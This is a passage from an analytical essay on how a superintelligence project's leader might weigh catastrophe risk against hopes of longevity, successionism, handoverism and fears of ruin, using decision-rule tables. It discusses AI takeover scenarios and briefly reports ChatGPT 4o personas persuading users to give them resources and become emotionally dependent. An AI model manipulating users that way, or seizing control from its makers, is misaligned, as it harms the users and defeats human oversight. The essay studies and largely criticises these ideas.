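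A leader's concern for other living people also affects how much risk he would accept. Bostrom argues that this concern roughly cancels out, because old people want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. That may be true across a population, but a project's leader is one person, and usually not a young one. Suppose the 80-year-old in the launch rule cares as much about one young grandchild as about himself. The child's yearly risk of dying is close to zero, so their average is 3%, and the highest risk at which he would launch falls from 37% to 23%. With three grandchildren it falls to 13%.

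A leader who cared equally about every living person would wait longer still. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. With s at 10%, the rule then gives a launch risk of about 7%. Bostrom's model uses a death rate of 2.5% a year because it spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years that the average person has left. But most people alive today are young, and their deaths are decades away. The 7% would rise over a long wait as they aged, but in the early years the model overstates the deaths from delay by a factor of about three.

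Haggstrom's other complaint is about consent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doesn't cite a survey, and Bostrom could reply that people may misjudge what they would enjoy. Haggstrom thinks overruling them on this ground would be extreme paternalism. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence.

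When a reader raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that someone can still set out the trade-offs to inform it. He expects the process that decides about AI won't be the most legitimate one anyway. His reply doesn't meet Haggstrom's demand, because a leader who launches for the sake of long life makes the choice for eight billion other people. A joint project would at least require several governments to agree, though governments also differ in how well they represent their people.

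### Longer lives without superintelligence

The hope of a longer life makes a leader less cautious only if the leader thinks superintelligence is the way to get it. Medical advances that don't depend on superintelligence would raise L0, the years a leader can expect to live without a launch, and so lower the break-even risk.

Putin and Xi, for example, have talked about transplants and biotechnology. If Xi, at 72, expected ordinary medicine to carry him to 150, he would have 78 years left without a launch. If superintelligence would add another ten, his break-even risk would be 10/88, or about 11%, compared with 20% for the baseline leader, because he would have so many years to lose.

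Bostrom accepts this point. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching, because most of them would still be alive. When he assumes that the yearly risk of death falls to one in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause for a system with a 50% starting risk grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If the leader also discounts the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%, the best pause grows to 14.9 years.

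A reader objected that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although one would change the conclusions considerably. Bostrom gave no number in his reply, but said that progress on ageing had been slow and that treatments might be too expensive to reach most people quickly. He added that AI systems short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he counted as another reason to pause as late as possible.

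Other readers brought up cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later doctors can revive them. It gives a person a small chance of a very long life without endangering anyone else. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve enough of the brain for revival, but notes that hardly anyone signs up. The low uptake could be evidence that most people value a small chance of living for centuries much less than the simplest model implies, though the strangeness of cryonics may also put them off.

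A leader who would risk the world for a longer life should want to fund this safer research first. A sole developer could offer the same compromise on a larger scale by using its weaker systems for medicine while holding back the strongest. That would give the leader some of the medical benefits early and reduce what they lose by waiting for the rest.

### How much a faint hope is worth

No one knows that superintelligence would bring 1,400-year lives, so a realistic leader would give that outcome some probability. The table again compares launching now with never launching. It assumes that a successful launch that doesn't bring such long lives brings the baseline 50 years, compared with 40 without a launch. Like Bostrom, it treats the yearly risk of death as constant in each case.

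| Chance that success brings a 1,400-year life | Break-even risk, all years equal | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 9% |
| 1% | 37% | 10% |
| 10% | 78% | 14% |
| 50% | 94% | 31% |
| 100% | 97% | 44% |

For someone who values every future year equally, a 1% chance of radical life extension nearly doubles the risk they would accept, and a 10% chance makes almost any launch look worthwhile. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year hardly reacts to either chance. The patient person is therefore the more dangerous head of an AI project, even though people would normally want patience in that role.

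The same patience should make that person willing to wait. In the timing model, a patient leader who is certain of a 1,400-year life still waits until the risk falls to 19% if safety work cuts the danger by 10% a year. The worst case is a leader who is patient about the distant future and believes that waiting won't make the launch safer. An elderly leader whose safety team has stopped making progress could easily come to believe this. The first model would then apply, in which the leader would accept a risk of up to 97%.

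## Accepting that AI replaces humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. In the decision rule, it raises C, the worth of the catastrophe outcome to the leader, even if the leader has no hope of surviving. A leader who hopes to live for centuries still loses everything if the launch fails, but a successionist may not feel that they have lost much. Many people care about things that will outlast them, such as their children or their life's work, and a successionist cares about AI in the same way.

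### Views that resemble successionism

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes successionists, who see AI as humanity's rightful heir. They think AI could become morally superior to us, so holding it back, or even aligning it with human values, would be wrong. They would hand the world over to AI even if humans went extinct.

| View | What its holder hopes for | Effect in the decision rule |
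|---|---|---|
| Successionism | AI takes humanity's place, even if people die out | Raises C |
| Transhumanism | People live on in enhanced or digital form | Raises L1 |
| Effective accelerationism | Technology advances as fast as possible | Raises C only for those who don't mind what happens to people |
| Support for AI rights | People treat AI systems well if the systems can suffer | None by itself |
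| Handoverism | A benevolent AI governs people, who are still alive | Raises C if the leader would be content under an AI that seized power |
| Openness to a distant handover | A wiser humanity decides much later whether to step aside | None, and it gives a reason to wait |

The boundary with transhumanism is the most disputed. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many technologists who reject successionism still want enhanced or uploaded humans to take over from ordinary ones. Some say ordinary people could live alongside the new kind. Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of these ideas, thinks that arrangement would soon end in replacement, because ordinary people would be using resources that the new kind could put to better use. This prediction may be too gloomy, since people do keep things they have no use for. Either way, a transhumanist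 leader expects to be among the survivors. An AI that killed everyone would destroy that hope, so C stays at zero.

The investor Peter Thiel's answer in a New York Times interview shows how hard it can be to tell the two views apart. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reports that when the interviewer asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated so long that the interviewer remarked on it. Thiel then said yes, and explained that he wanted technology to transform people's bodies and minds. The hesitation is striking, but the explanation is transhumanist.

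The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement in 2022. Samuel quotes him as writing that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which is close to successionism. But the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", says in his own manifesto that people will always be the masters of technology. Many people who call themselves accelerationists may only want faster growth and fewer rules.

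Supporters of AI rights can also want humanity to survive. In his essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit calls successionism false and dangerous, but he also considers it unsound to deny flatly that AI systems could matter morally. He allows that some future version of humanity might want to hand over to AI, but accuses successionists of sliding from this modest claim to the much bolder one that the kinds of replacement likely to happen soon, if nobody prevents them, would be good.

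### Machines as children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this view its best-known metaphor in the title of his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He later explained that he was less alarmed than many people by superior machines because he considered them humanity's progeny, "ourselves in more potent form".

1. Parents can reasonably accept that their children will take their place.
2. What makes someone your child, in the sense that matters here, is that you brought them into being and passed on what you know. Shared genes aren't necessary.
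3. Humans build AI and pass on their knowledge to it.
4. So humans can reasonably accept that AI will take their place.

A researcher from a major AI company relied on the third step at a symposium that Samuel attended. He told her that humans had trained AI on their own writing, so the human spirit would live on even if no humans did, and that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with that.

The first step is the weakest, because parents accept that their children will succeed them expecting that the children won't kill them. An AI takeover would kill the parents and their biological children too. Kulveit adds that most people want their own children to inherit the future, which successionism denies them. Moravec could answer that he imagined a comfortable retirement for humanity, with people giving way once they had nothing more to contribute. That would save the argument if the succession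 were slow and peaceful, but a leader deciding whether to launch faces the chance that it will be violent.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), has defended succession in several talks. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single body speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable. All four steps are predictions, and they could all come true even if the outcome were terrible.

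Sutton then gave his reason for welcoming the outcome. He said people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. If he is right that this is a choice, a leader could raise C from 0 to 40 without learning anything new about AI.

Sutton also says that people guide their children instead of treating them as machines that must be controlled. But parents do control small children, and give them more freedom as they show good judgement. Parents also know what children usually become, having been children themselves. Neither kind of reassurance exists for a superintelligence. Sutton could reply that people who never give an AI more freedom will never learn whether it deserves trust. That is a good reason for limited trials but a poor one for giving up control all at once.

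### Better lives and better minds

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a more demanding case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He starts from the premise that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. He then supposes that engineers will be able to create artificial beings with any physical and psychological traits they choose, including traits that would give these beings better lives than ours. He concludes that, because the planet's resources are limited, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

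One objection is that nobody wrongs a being by failing to create it. On a person-affecting view, people who make way for artificial beings lose a great deal, and those beings would lose nothing by never existing. Defenders of Shiller's position can reply that most people think it matters what kind of world they leave to future generations, even though today's choices determine which people will be born. This is a serious reply, and philosophers have argued for decades about how widely it applies.

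The argument assumes that replacing humanity would require only a small sacrifice. Killing eight billion people would not meet that condition, so the argument could at most justify a gradual extinction in which people stop having children, and many people would consider even that a heavy sacrifice. It does not justify a leader gambling with the lives of people already born.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the symposium that Samuel attended and coined the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. At the event, he compared consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He argued that humanity carries the flame now, but AI might carry it much further, and people should be willing to let it. Shapiro (2026), a commentator describing a position he used to hold, says in *AI is not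 your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella believes in a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

Shapiro finds part of the case compelling. He sees no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines, unless they have souls or some other non-physical gift. But even if machines became more able than humans, it wouldn't follow that they should replace them. Most people would reject the same inference about a more able and a less able person.

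Another argument is based on physics. Verdon says that the universe tends toward futures in which matter captures more energy and turns more of it into entropy, and that e/acc aims to help this process along. Even if he is right about the physics, it doesn't follow that anyone should want what the universe tends toward. Stars tend to burn out, for example, but nobody has a duty to make that happen faster.

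Samuel herself objects to the idea of a more valuable species. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. A successionist can reply that conscious AIs would value their own lives too, and that people once used similar reasoning to ignore the interests of foreigners and animals. That comparison supports giving AI systems moral consideration if they turn out to have interests. It is a weaker argument for replacing humanity, because extending moral concern to foreigners and animals didn't require anyone to disappear.

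### What a failed launch would leave behind

The arguments for a worthy successor describe a well-designed AI, but C is the worth of the outcome if the launch fails. A takeover happens when developers try to give a system one character and it turns out to have another. Engineers who could choose an AI's traits as freely as Shiller supposes could also build an AI that didn't kill anyone. A takeover is therefore evidence that the developers lacked the skill they would need to design a good successor.

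Some people defend a weaker claim, that even an AI that took control against its makers' wishes would not end all future value. Such a system could live a life worth living without sharing its makers' goals. It might have experiences, curiosity or something like friendship, and it would have learned a great deal from human writing. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, treated the claim as an open question in *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018) and thought it deserved more research.

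The main doubt is whether the AIs that replaced us would experience anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes the worst case, a civilisation with astonishing technology and nobody in it who feels anything, which he calls a Disneyland without children. A superintelligence might be conscious, but its intelligence wouldn't prove that it was, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. Faggella's torch metaphor works only if the AI has experiences, since without them the flame would be out.

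A conscious successor could also be miserable. Animals evolved to feel pain because it helped them survive, and an AI that competed with copies of itself might benefit from something similar. A leader who took this possibility seriously would consider some outcomes worse than a future with no conscious life.

People will find it hard to judge from conversations with AI systems whether those systems would be good successors to humanity. Kulveit notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, persuaded users to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights. He warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. He also thinks AI systems will only get better at manipulation. An AI's claim that it would be a good successor is therefore poor evidence, though the claim could be true.

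This uncertainty makes waiting the better choice even for someone who likes the idea of succession. Suppose that a world run by conscious, flourishing AIs is worth 100, one run by unconscious AIs is worth 0, and one run by humans is worth 60. If there is a 50% chance that the AIs would be conscious, replacing humanity now has an expected worth of 50. If people first found out whether the AIs were conscious, and stepped aside only if they were, the expected worth would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. Humans could still hand over the world after another century of research, but if they were replaced by AIs that turned out to feel nothing, the replacement could not be undone.

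### Who has the right to decide

Even a correct argument for replacement wouldn't settle who may act on it. Kulveit thinks that most people don't want replacement, so it would have to come by force or trickery, and that neither would make it right. He adds that the people alive today have no authority to make this decision for everyone who might live later, or against the wishes of the ancestors who struggled to bring them into existence.

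Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a similar complaint about AI companies in general. Amodei says that democratic processes should govern AI, but the article argues that a truly democratic process would start with the question of whether to build it at all. This objection applies more strongly to successionists, because Amodei at least says he wants people to remain in charge after AI is built.

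A successionist might reply that nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution, which also changed the lives of everyone born later. Large changes do rarely wait for consent, but later generations were alive to regulate factories, form unions and clean up rivers. Humans replaced by AI would not be alive to correct anything. Another reply is that conscious AIs could eventually outnumber humans so greatly that their interests would outweigh ours. But few people would think a government had won an election fairly if it had imported voters to get a majority, and creating a majority of AIs is unfair for the same reason.

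These objections won't necessarily move a successionist who has the power to act alone. Someone can accept that they have no right to decide and still not be very sorry if the launch goes wrong. The objection about authority restrains leaders who care about legitimacy, but it doesn't change C.

### Why builders might come to believe it

In his essay, Kulveit considers why successionism might spread, without judging whether it is true. He starts with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Most people who work on advanced AI know the basic argument that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. He adds that people may dread a catastrophe, grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, or fear ending up on the losing side of history. The idea that AI could end life also conflicts with technology's long record of improving it.

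People keep recombining old ideas, and combinations spread when they relieve the strain. Successionism relieves much of it by presenting the builder as a hero, the future as good, and losing to AI as a step in cosmic evolution. It draws on existing ideas, including pessimism about human nature, the campaign against speciesism, and the image of AI as a child. Kulveit says that other beliefs relieve the strain more often, such as the belief that it is better for the good guys to build AI first, or that the risk isn't very high.

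Kulveit's account implies that successionism should be most common among people who work closest to the frontier, and should become more common as powerful AI approaches. Researchers could test this with repeated anonymous surveys inside and outside the AI companies, but Kulveit offers no such data. Moravec also doesn't fit the account well, since he published *Mind Children* decades before anyone had much reason to feel guilty about building superintelligence.

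The obvious criticism is that a comforting belief can be true. A frightened patient who believes their illness is curable may be right. Kulveit doesn't claim otherwise, and he puts his direct objections in an appendix. The same kind of explanation applies to his own side, because people who dislike AI may find it comforting to believe that machines could never matter morally.

If this explanation is right, successionism would spread among AI researchers whether or not it was true, so its popularity among them is no reason to think they have seen something outsiders missed. Their arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

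If Kulveit is right, the belief may also be easier to change than it looks. Someone who adopted it to live with a race they felt unable to stop would need it less if they led the only developer, because they could then stop. But people often keep a belief after the original reason for it has gone, especially if they have defended it in public.

### Page, Musk and the people in charge

The most famous case is an argument between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. Max Tegmark, a physicist who was present, describes it in *Life 3.0* (2017). At a party in California's Napa Valley, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that people should let digital minds be free. Musk asked how Page could be sure that such minds wouldn't destroy what people care about. Page accused him of being a "speciesist", someone who treats silicon-based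 life as inferior just because it isn't carbon-based.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk dates the argument to 2013 and has Musk answer that yes, he is pro-human. Vox and other outlets date it to 2015, so Musk and Page may have argued more than once. These accounts come from Musk and from other guests. Musk has an interest in making Page sound callous, because he has often told the story to explain why he helped to found OpenAI as a rival to Google. Tegmark's version is more useful evidence because he liked both men and described Page's reasons with some sympathy.

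Musk's own view has become harder to determine. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. It does read that way, but we can't tell from a single sentence on social media whether people would still be around afterwards. Musk has also funded brain implants that he hopes will let people keep up with AI.

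Altman used the same metaphor in his 2017 blog post "The Merge", which Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes. He guessed that humans would either be the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it, and he called a merger probably the best case. The Truthdig article treats his preference for merging as a wish for human extinction because merged people would no longer be biological. But Altman presented fading away as the outcome to avoid, and Torres, one of his harshest critics, says he doesn't appear to be a successionist.

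### How common the view is

Samuel writes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Her best evidence is the guest list of the symposium, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. But Faggella told one speaker, who wanted to keep AI as a tool, that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that the majority view there was rare elsewhere. An invitation-only meeting on worthy successors will attract people drawn to the idea, and a few guests can't show what thousands of their colleagues think.

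The other reports have similar weaknesses. In a Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price described a group of "cheerful apocalyptics" in the AI industry. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises the essay, but a few examples cannot prove the claim in its headline. Shapiro thinks that the number of people voicing this view is growing but still small. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote in 2024 that, as he remembered it, more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction risk argued that human extinction from AI would be morally okay, and about another 5% argued that it would be good. His figures depend on whom he happened to meet and what he remembered.

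The evidence about successionism among AI developers and their leaders is therefore anecdotal. Better evidence is hard to get because the view is taboo. Samuel could attend the symposium only if she promised to name nobody except the keynote speakers, and a chief executive would have far more to lose than a researcher by admitting to the view.

How common these views are among ordinary staff may matter less than what a few people believe. The writer Jasmine Sun said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs matter enormously to everyone else. Suppose that Critch's two groups together make up 10% of the people who could plausibly run a project. A leader chosen at random from those people would have a 10% chance of being a successionist. Under MacAskill's plan, at least six of the nine founding members would have to agree to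 a deployment. If each had an independent 10% chance of having a successionist leader, the chance that six or more did would be about 1 in 16,000.

### Letting AI rule the living

Handoverism seems to be much more common than successionism. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a big AI company who told her that an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, would end up ruling everyone. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. After only three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had found that many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes.

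Williams (2026) estimates in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover to AI, with a higher share inside the companies. Her estimate is an impression, not a survey result, but it suggests that caring about AI safety doesn't keep people from supporting a handover. The two may even go together, since people who expect humans to lose control have the most reason to think about which AI should have it.

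The question became a public dispute in late November 2026, when Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives at other companies objected to a view common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the report described a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, rejected any transfer of control over society, and Altman had called for people to keep authority over the future. Both men compete with Anthropic, so they benefit if the public thinks Anthropic wants AI to rule.

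Amodei denied it, saying that the case against autocracy applies "word for word against governance by AI" (NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). Williams doesn't believe him, because of Amodei's essays and what other Anthropic leaders have said more openly. *Being Against Handoverism*, a newsletter post critical of all the companies' plans, finds that the denial matches Amodei's public statements over the years, and the closest thing to a contradiction it found was a slide in a 2023 company presentation. Outsiders can't rule out that he privately thinks otherwise, but the public record favours his denial.

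A leader who accepts handing power to AI does not necessarily accept extinction, but may worry less about a takeover that leaves people alive. Suppose a leader thinks half of AI takeovers would kill everyone and half would leave people comfortable under a benevolent AI, and values life under such an AI at 40 years. C is then 20, and the break-even risk rises from 20% to 33%. But an AI that takes power against its makers' wishes is less likely to be benevolent than one that is deliberately given power, so this leader may be making the same mistake as a successionist who expects a failed launch to produce a well-designed successor.

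### What it does to the break-even risk

A leader who values a world in which AI has replaced humanity as much as their own remaining 40 years has a C of 40, which puts the break-even risk at 100%. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, launching is worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 40 = 41 and stopping is worth 40, so this leader would launch despite a 90% chance that the system kills them. A leader with a C of 45 would launch even if the catastrophe were certain.

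To reach 100%, the leader has to be sure the successor would be good. The table assumes a good successor is worth 40 to the leader and a bad or unconscious one is worth nothing.

| Leader's confidence that a takeover would produce a good successor | C | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20% |
| 10% | 4 | 22% |
| 25% | 10 | 25% |
| 50% | 20 | 33% |
| 75% | 30 | 50% |
| 90% | 36 | 71% |
| 100% | 40 | 100% |

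Doubt therefore lowers the break-even risk quickly. If the leader thinks the AI has a 50% chance of being conscious, and that a conscious one has a 50% chance of living well, their confidence is 25% and their break-even risk is 25%. If they also see a 25% chance that the successors would suffer, and value that outcome at −40, C falls back to zero and the break-even risk to 20%. So the arguments about consciousness and about what a failed launch would produce could change a successionist's decision, even if the arguments about legitimacy don't.

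Successionism is more dangerous when combined with other hopes. For the leader who expects power worth 20 extra years of life, 50% confidence in a good successor raises the break-even risk from 43% to 60%.

A successionist who cares about the distant future also has reason to be patient. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that on a utilitarian view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the future could be so long and so large. By the same reasoning, someone who wants AI to fill the universe with happy minds would lose very little by spending a century making sure that those minds are conscious and happy. A leader who claims to act for the good of the universe but is in a hurry probably has some other motive, such as wanting to see that future themselves.

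This kind of patience might not protect anyone alive today. A successionist leading the only developer could spend the time studying whether the AI has experiences and good values, and pay little attention to whether people could shut it down. Encouraging results would raise the risk to humans that the leader would accept. If another ten years of work raised their confidence in the successor from 50% to 90%, their break-even risk would rise from 33% to 71%.

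## Believing that ruin is coming anyway

A successionist may not mind much if AI replaces humanity. Other leaders would mind terribly, and they accept that a launch could kill everyone. They still want to launch because they think the world is heading for ruin without it. In the decision rule, this belief lowers L0, the years expected without a launch.

If the baseline leader expects 20 years without a launch instead of 40, perhaps because they think nuclear war is likely, the break-even risk rises from 20% to (50 − 20) / 50, or 60%.

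Expecting ruin raises the risk a leader would accept only if the leader also thinks a successful launch would prevent the ruin. If a war would halve their remaining years with or without AI, L1 would fall from 50 to 25 and their remaining years without a launch would fall from 40 to 20. The break-even risk would still be (25 − 20) / 25, or 20%.

### AI as a rescue

Hassabis holds both beliefs in a mild form. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, quotes him saying he would be "very worried about society today" if he didn't know that something as transformative as AI was coming. "I think we need the cavalry today," he said. He doubts countries will act together quickly enough on climate change, so he expects the solution to come from technology. He also sees a significant risk of losing control of AGI, and thinks nobody knows enough yet to put a number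 on it.

In the same interview, he said he loses sleep over whether countries and companies will cooperate as AGI gets close. If he is right about climate change, he has reason to expect poor cooperation on AI too. Pessimism about human institutions lowers L0, but it should also raise p. AlphaFold, Hassabis's best-known success, also suggests a safer kind of rescue. It predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize, but it solves one scientific problem and isn't a general intelligence. If similar tools can help with disease and clean energy, the world without a superintelligence looks less hopeless.

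Musk, whose companies sell AI and robots, predicts that without AI and robots the United States is "1,000% going to go bankrupt" and fail as a country (Fortune, 2026). Interest on the country's $38.5 trillion debt costs about $1 trillion a year, more than the military budget. But most people survive a national bankruptcy, and billionaires can do so in comfort, so this kind of ruin should hardly lower a leader's L0.

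Hoping to grow out of debt is also a weak reason to risk extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, models a planner who, as in Jones's model, accepts very little risk if extra income loses its value fairly quickly as people get richer, however fast the economy grows.

### A government that fears other catastrophes

Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill an AI leader, just as AI could. Each has a hazard, which is the probability per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. As with Bostrom's surgical patient, the risk on any one day is small but adds up over time.

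Binder's timing rule, to launch once the risk falls to d / (d + s), also works for a government. The rate of safety progress, s, stays the same, but d becomes the combined yearly risk of the other catastrophes that superintelligence might prevent. Binder uses 0.1% a year for human extinction, but suggests that a government threatened by nuclear war might use a figure closer to 1% even in fairly peaceful times. In the table, safety work is assumed to cut the danger of a launch by 10% a year.

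| Hazard without a launch | Chance of ruin within a century | Risk at which to launch | Wait from a starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 10% | 1% | 39 years |
| 0.5% a year | 39% | 5% | 24 years |
| 1% a year | 63% | 9% | 17 years |
| 2.5% a year | 92% | 20% | 9 years |

The last row, a 2.5% yearly risk of ruin, has the same effect as expecting to live 20 more years instead of 40, because it doubles the baseline leader's yearly risk of dying, which is also 2.5%. A leader who reaches a break-even risk of 60% this way must think civilisation has about an 8% chance of lasting the century. Even then, under the timing rule, a government with this fear should wait until the risk falls to 20%, as long as safety work keeps making progress.

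Exaggerating the other dangers raises the chance of ruin. Suppose the true hazard from those dangers is 0.1%, and the danger of a launch starts at 50%. A government that knows this waits 39 years and has a 95% chance of avoiding both kinds of catastrophe. A government that believes the hazard is 1% launches after 17 years and has an 89% chance. The tenfold overestimate more than doubles the chance of ruin.

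The model also implies that if the hazard never falls, a government should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, because ruin is otherwise certain in the long run. But treaties, vaccines and better safeguards on weapons can lower the hazard without a superintelligence. A successful launch might also remove only part of the hazard. If it halved a hazard of 1% a year, then under Bostrom's version of the formula the government should wait until the risk from launching fell to about 5%.

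### Why more fear can mean less prevention

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction invest less in preventing it. People care less about a future they are unlikely to see, so they grow more impatient and invest less in anything that pays off later. By this argument, a leader who sees danger everywhere would do less to prevent it.

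In their model, each year a person of any age has a probability m of dying, and humanity has a probability M of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit by (1 − m)(1 − M) for every year they must wait for it. The two risks have the same effect on this value because either one would kill the person.

If births replace deaths, and people care as much about their descendants' consumption as about their own, the multiplier becomes 1 − M. Children carry on after a parent's death, so m drops out, but M remains because extinction leaves no descendants.

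Suppose m is 2.5% and people's estimate of M rises from zero to 1%. For a selfish person, the value today of a benefit 30 years away falls from 47% of its full value to 35%. For someone who cares fully about descendants, it falls from 100% to 74%. Both values fall by about a quarter, so caring about descendants makes a person more patient but doesn't stop a fear of extinction from reducing that patience. A terminal diagnosis would make the selfish person more impatient but wouldn't change the other person's patience.

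Growiec and Prettner also consider a version with a "selfish gene" that cares about copies of itself. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so having children only partly makes up for the parent's death. Extinction risk makes people more impatient in every version, but this depends on their not knowing when extinction will come. If everyone knew the date, extinction would not change how they weighed the years before it.

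The step from impatience to less prevention is less certain, because prevention changes M. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a measure will work. The paradox also depends on the kind of measure. A selfish person with m at 2.5% expects about 29 more years if M is 1% and 20 if M is 2.5%. Cutting M by half a percentage point adds 4.8 years if M is 1% but only 2.2 if M is 2.5%, as the paradox predicts. Halving M adds 4.8 years in the first case and 6.7 in the second, so greater fear makes that measure more attractive.

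The head of a sole developer can take this second kind of measure. If the project causes most of the danger, stopping it removes most of the danger. The paradox fits a citizen or a small country better, since neither can do much about M.

No one has directly tested the theory, and the effect could be small in practice. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments that puts adults' average discount rate at about 33% a year, compared with about 5% in most models of whole economies. One more percentage point would hardly change the behaviour of someone who already discounts at 33%.

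### Whether somebody will build it in any case

A leader can also expect the ruin to come from AI that somebody else builds. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues in general terms that nobody can prevent this kind of technology. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but can't keep from reaching the valley floor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job.

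Their evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 existed from around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

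Barnett and colleagues limit their claim to technologies that offer a quick, overwhelming advantage and have no good substitute. Their examples are nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them, and strong encryption, which the American government failed to restrict in the 1990s. They argue that two apparent counterexamples fall outside these limits. The United States nearly gave up building nuclear power stations, but it had coal and gas to use instead. Countries have held back from human cloning, but cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

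The title of Drago's *Technocalvinism* refers to the doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago argues that people have more choice than this. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal. The AI boom also began with choices that made little commercial sense at the time, since OpenAI started on donations and Google published the research behind today's language models.

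The last example is the most telling, because it shows that people chose to make AI arrive sooner. But a few willing funders can speed up a technology, while slowing it down requires everyone able to build it to hold back. Most of Drago's examples are of people speeding things up, so they don't show that the world could agree to stop.

He also calls the claim unfalsifiable. If a country gives up a technology, a believer can say that the technology's advantage wasn't overwhelming, and if a country adopts it late, that adoption was inevitable. The complaint is fair unless the believer says in advance which technologies count. Nuclear weapons do count, but they support both sides. Only nine countries have them eighty years after the first one, although many more could have built them.

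Drago also suspects a motive, because the Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. People who think an outcome is certain, he says, have no need to work for it. But Barnett and colleagues also think full automation is good and want it sooner, so recruiting for it doesn't quite contradict their forecast. They didn't invent the prediction to suit the company, either. Kulveit found much the same forecast, with a different attitude to it, in a comment Barnett had written two years earlier. Drago has his own commercial interest, because his company builds AI meant to assist workers.

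### Inevitable by when, and at what risk

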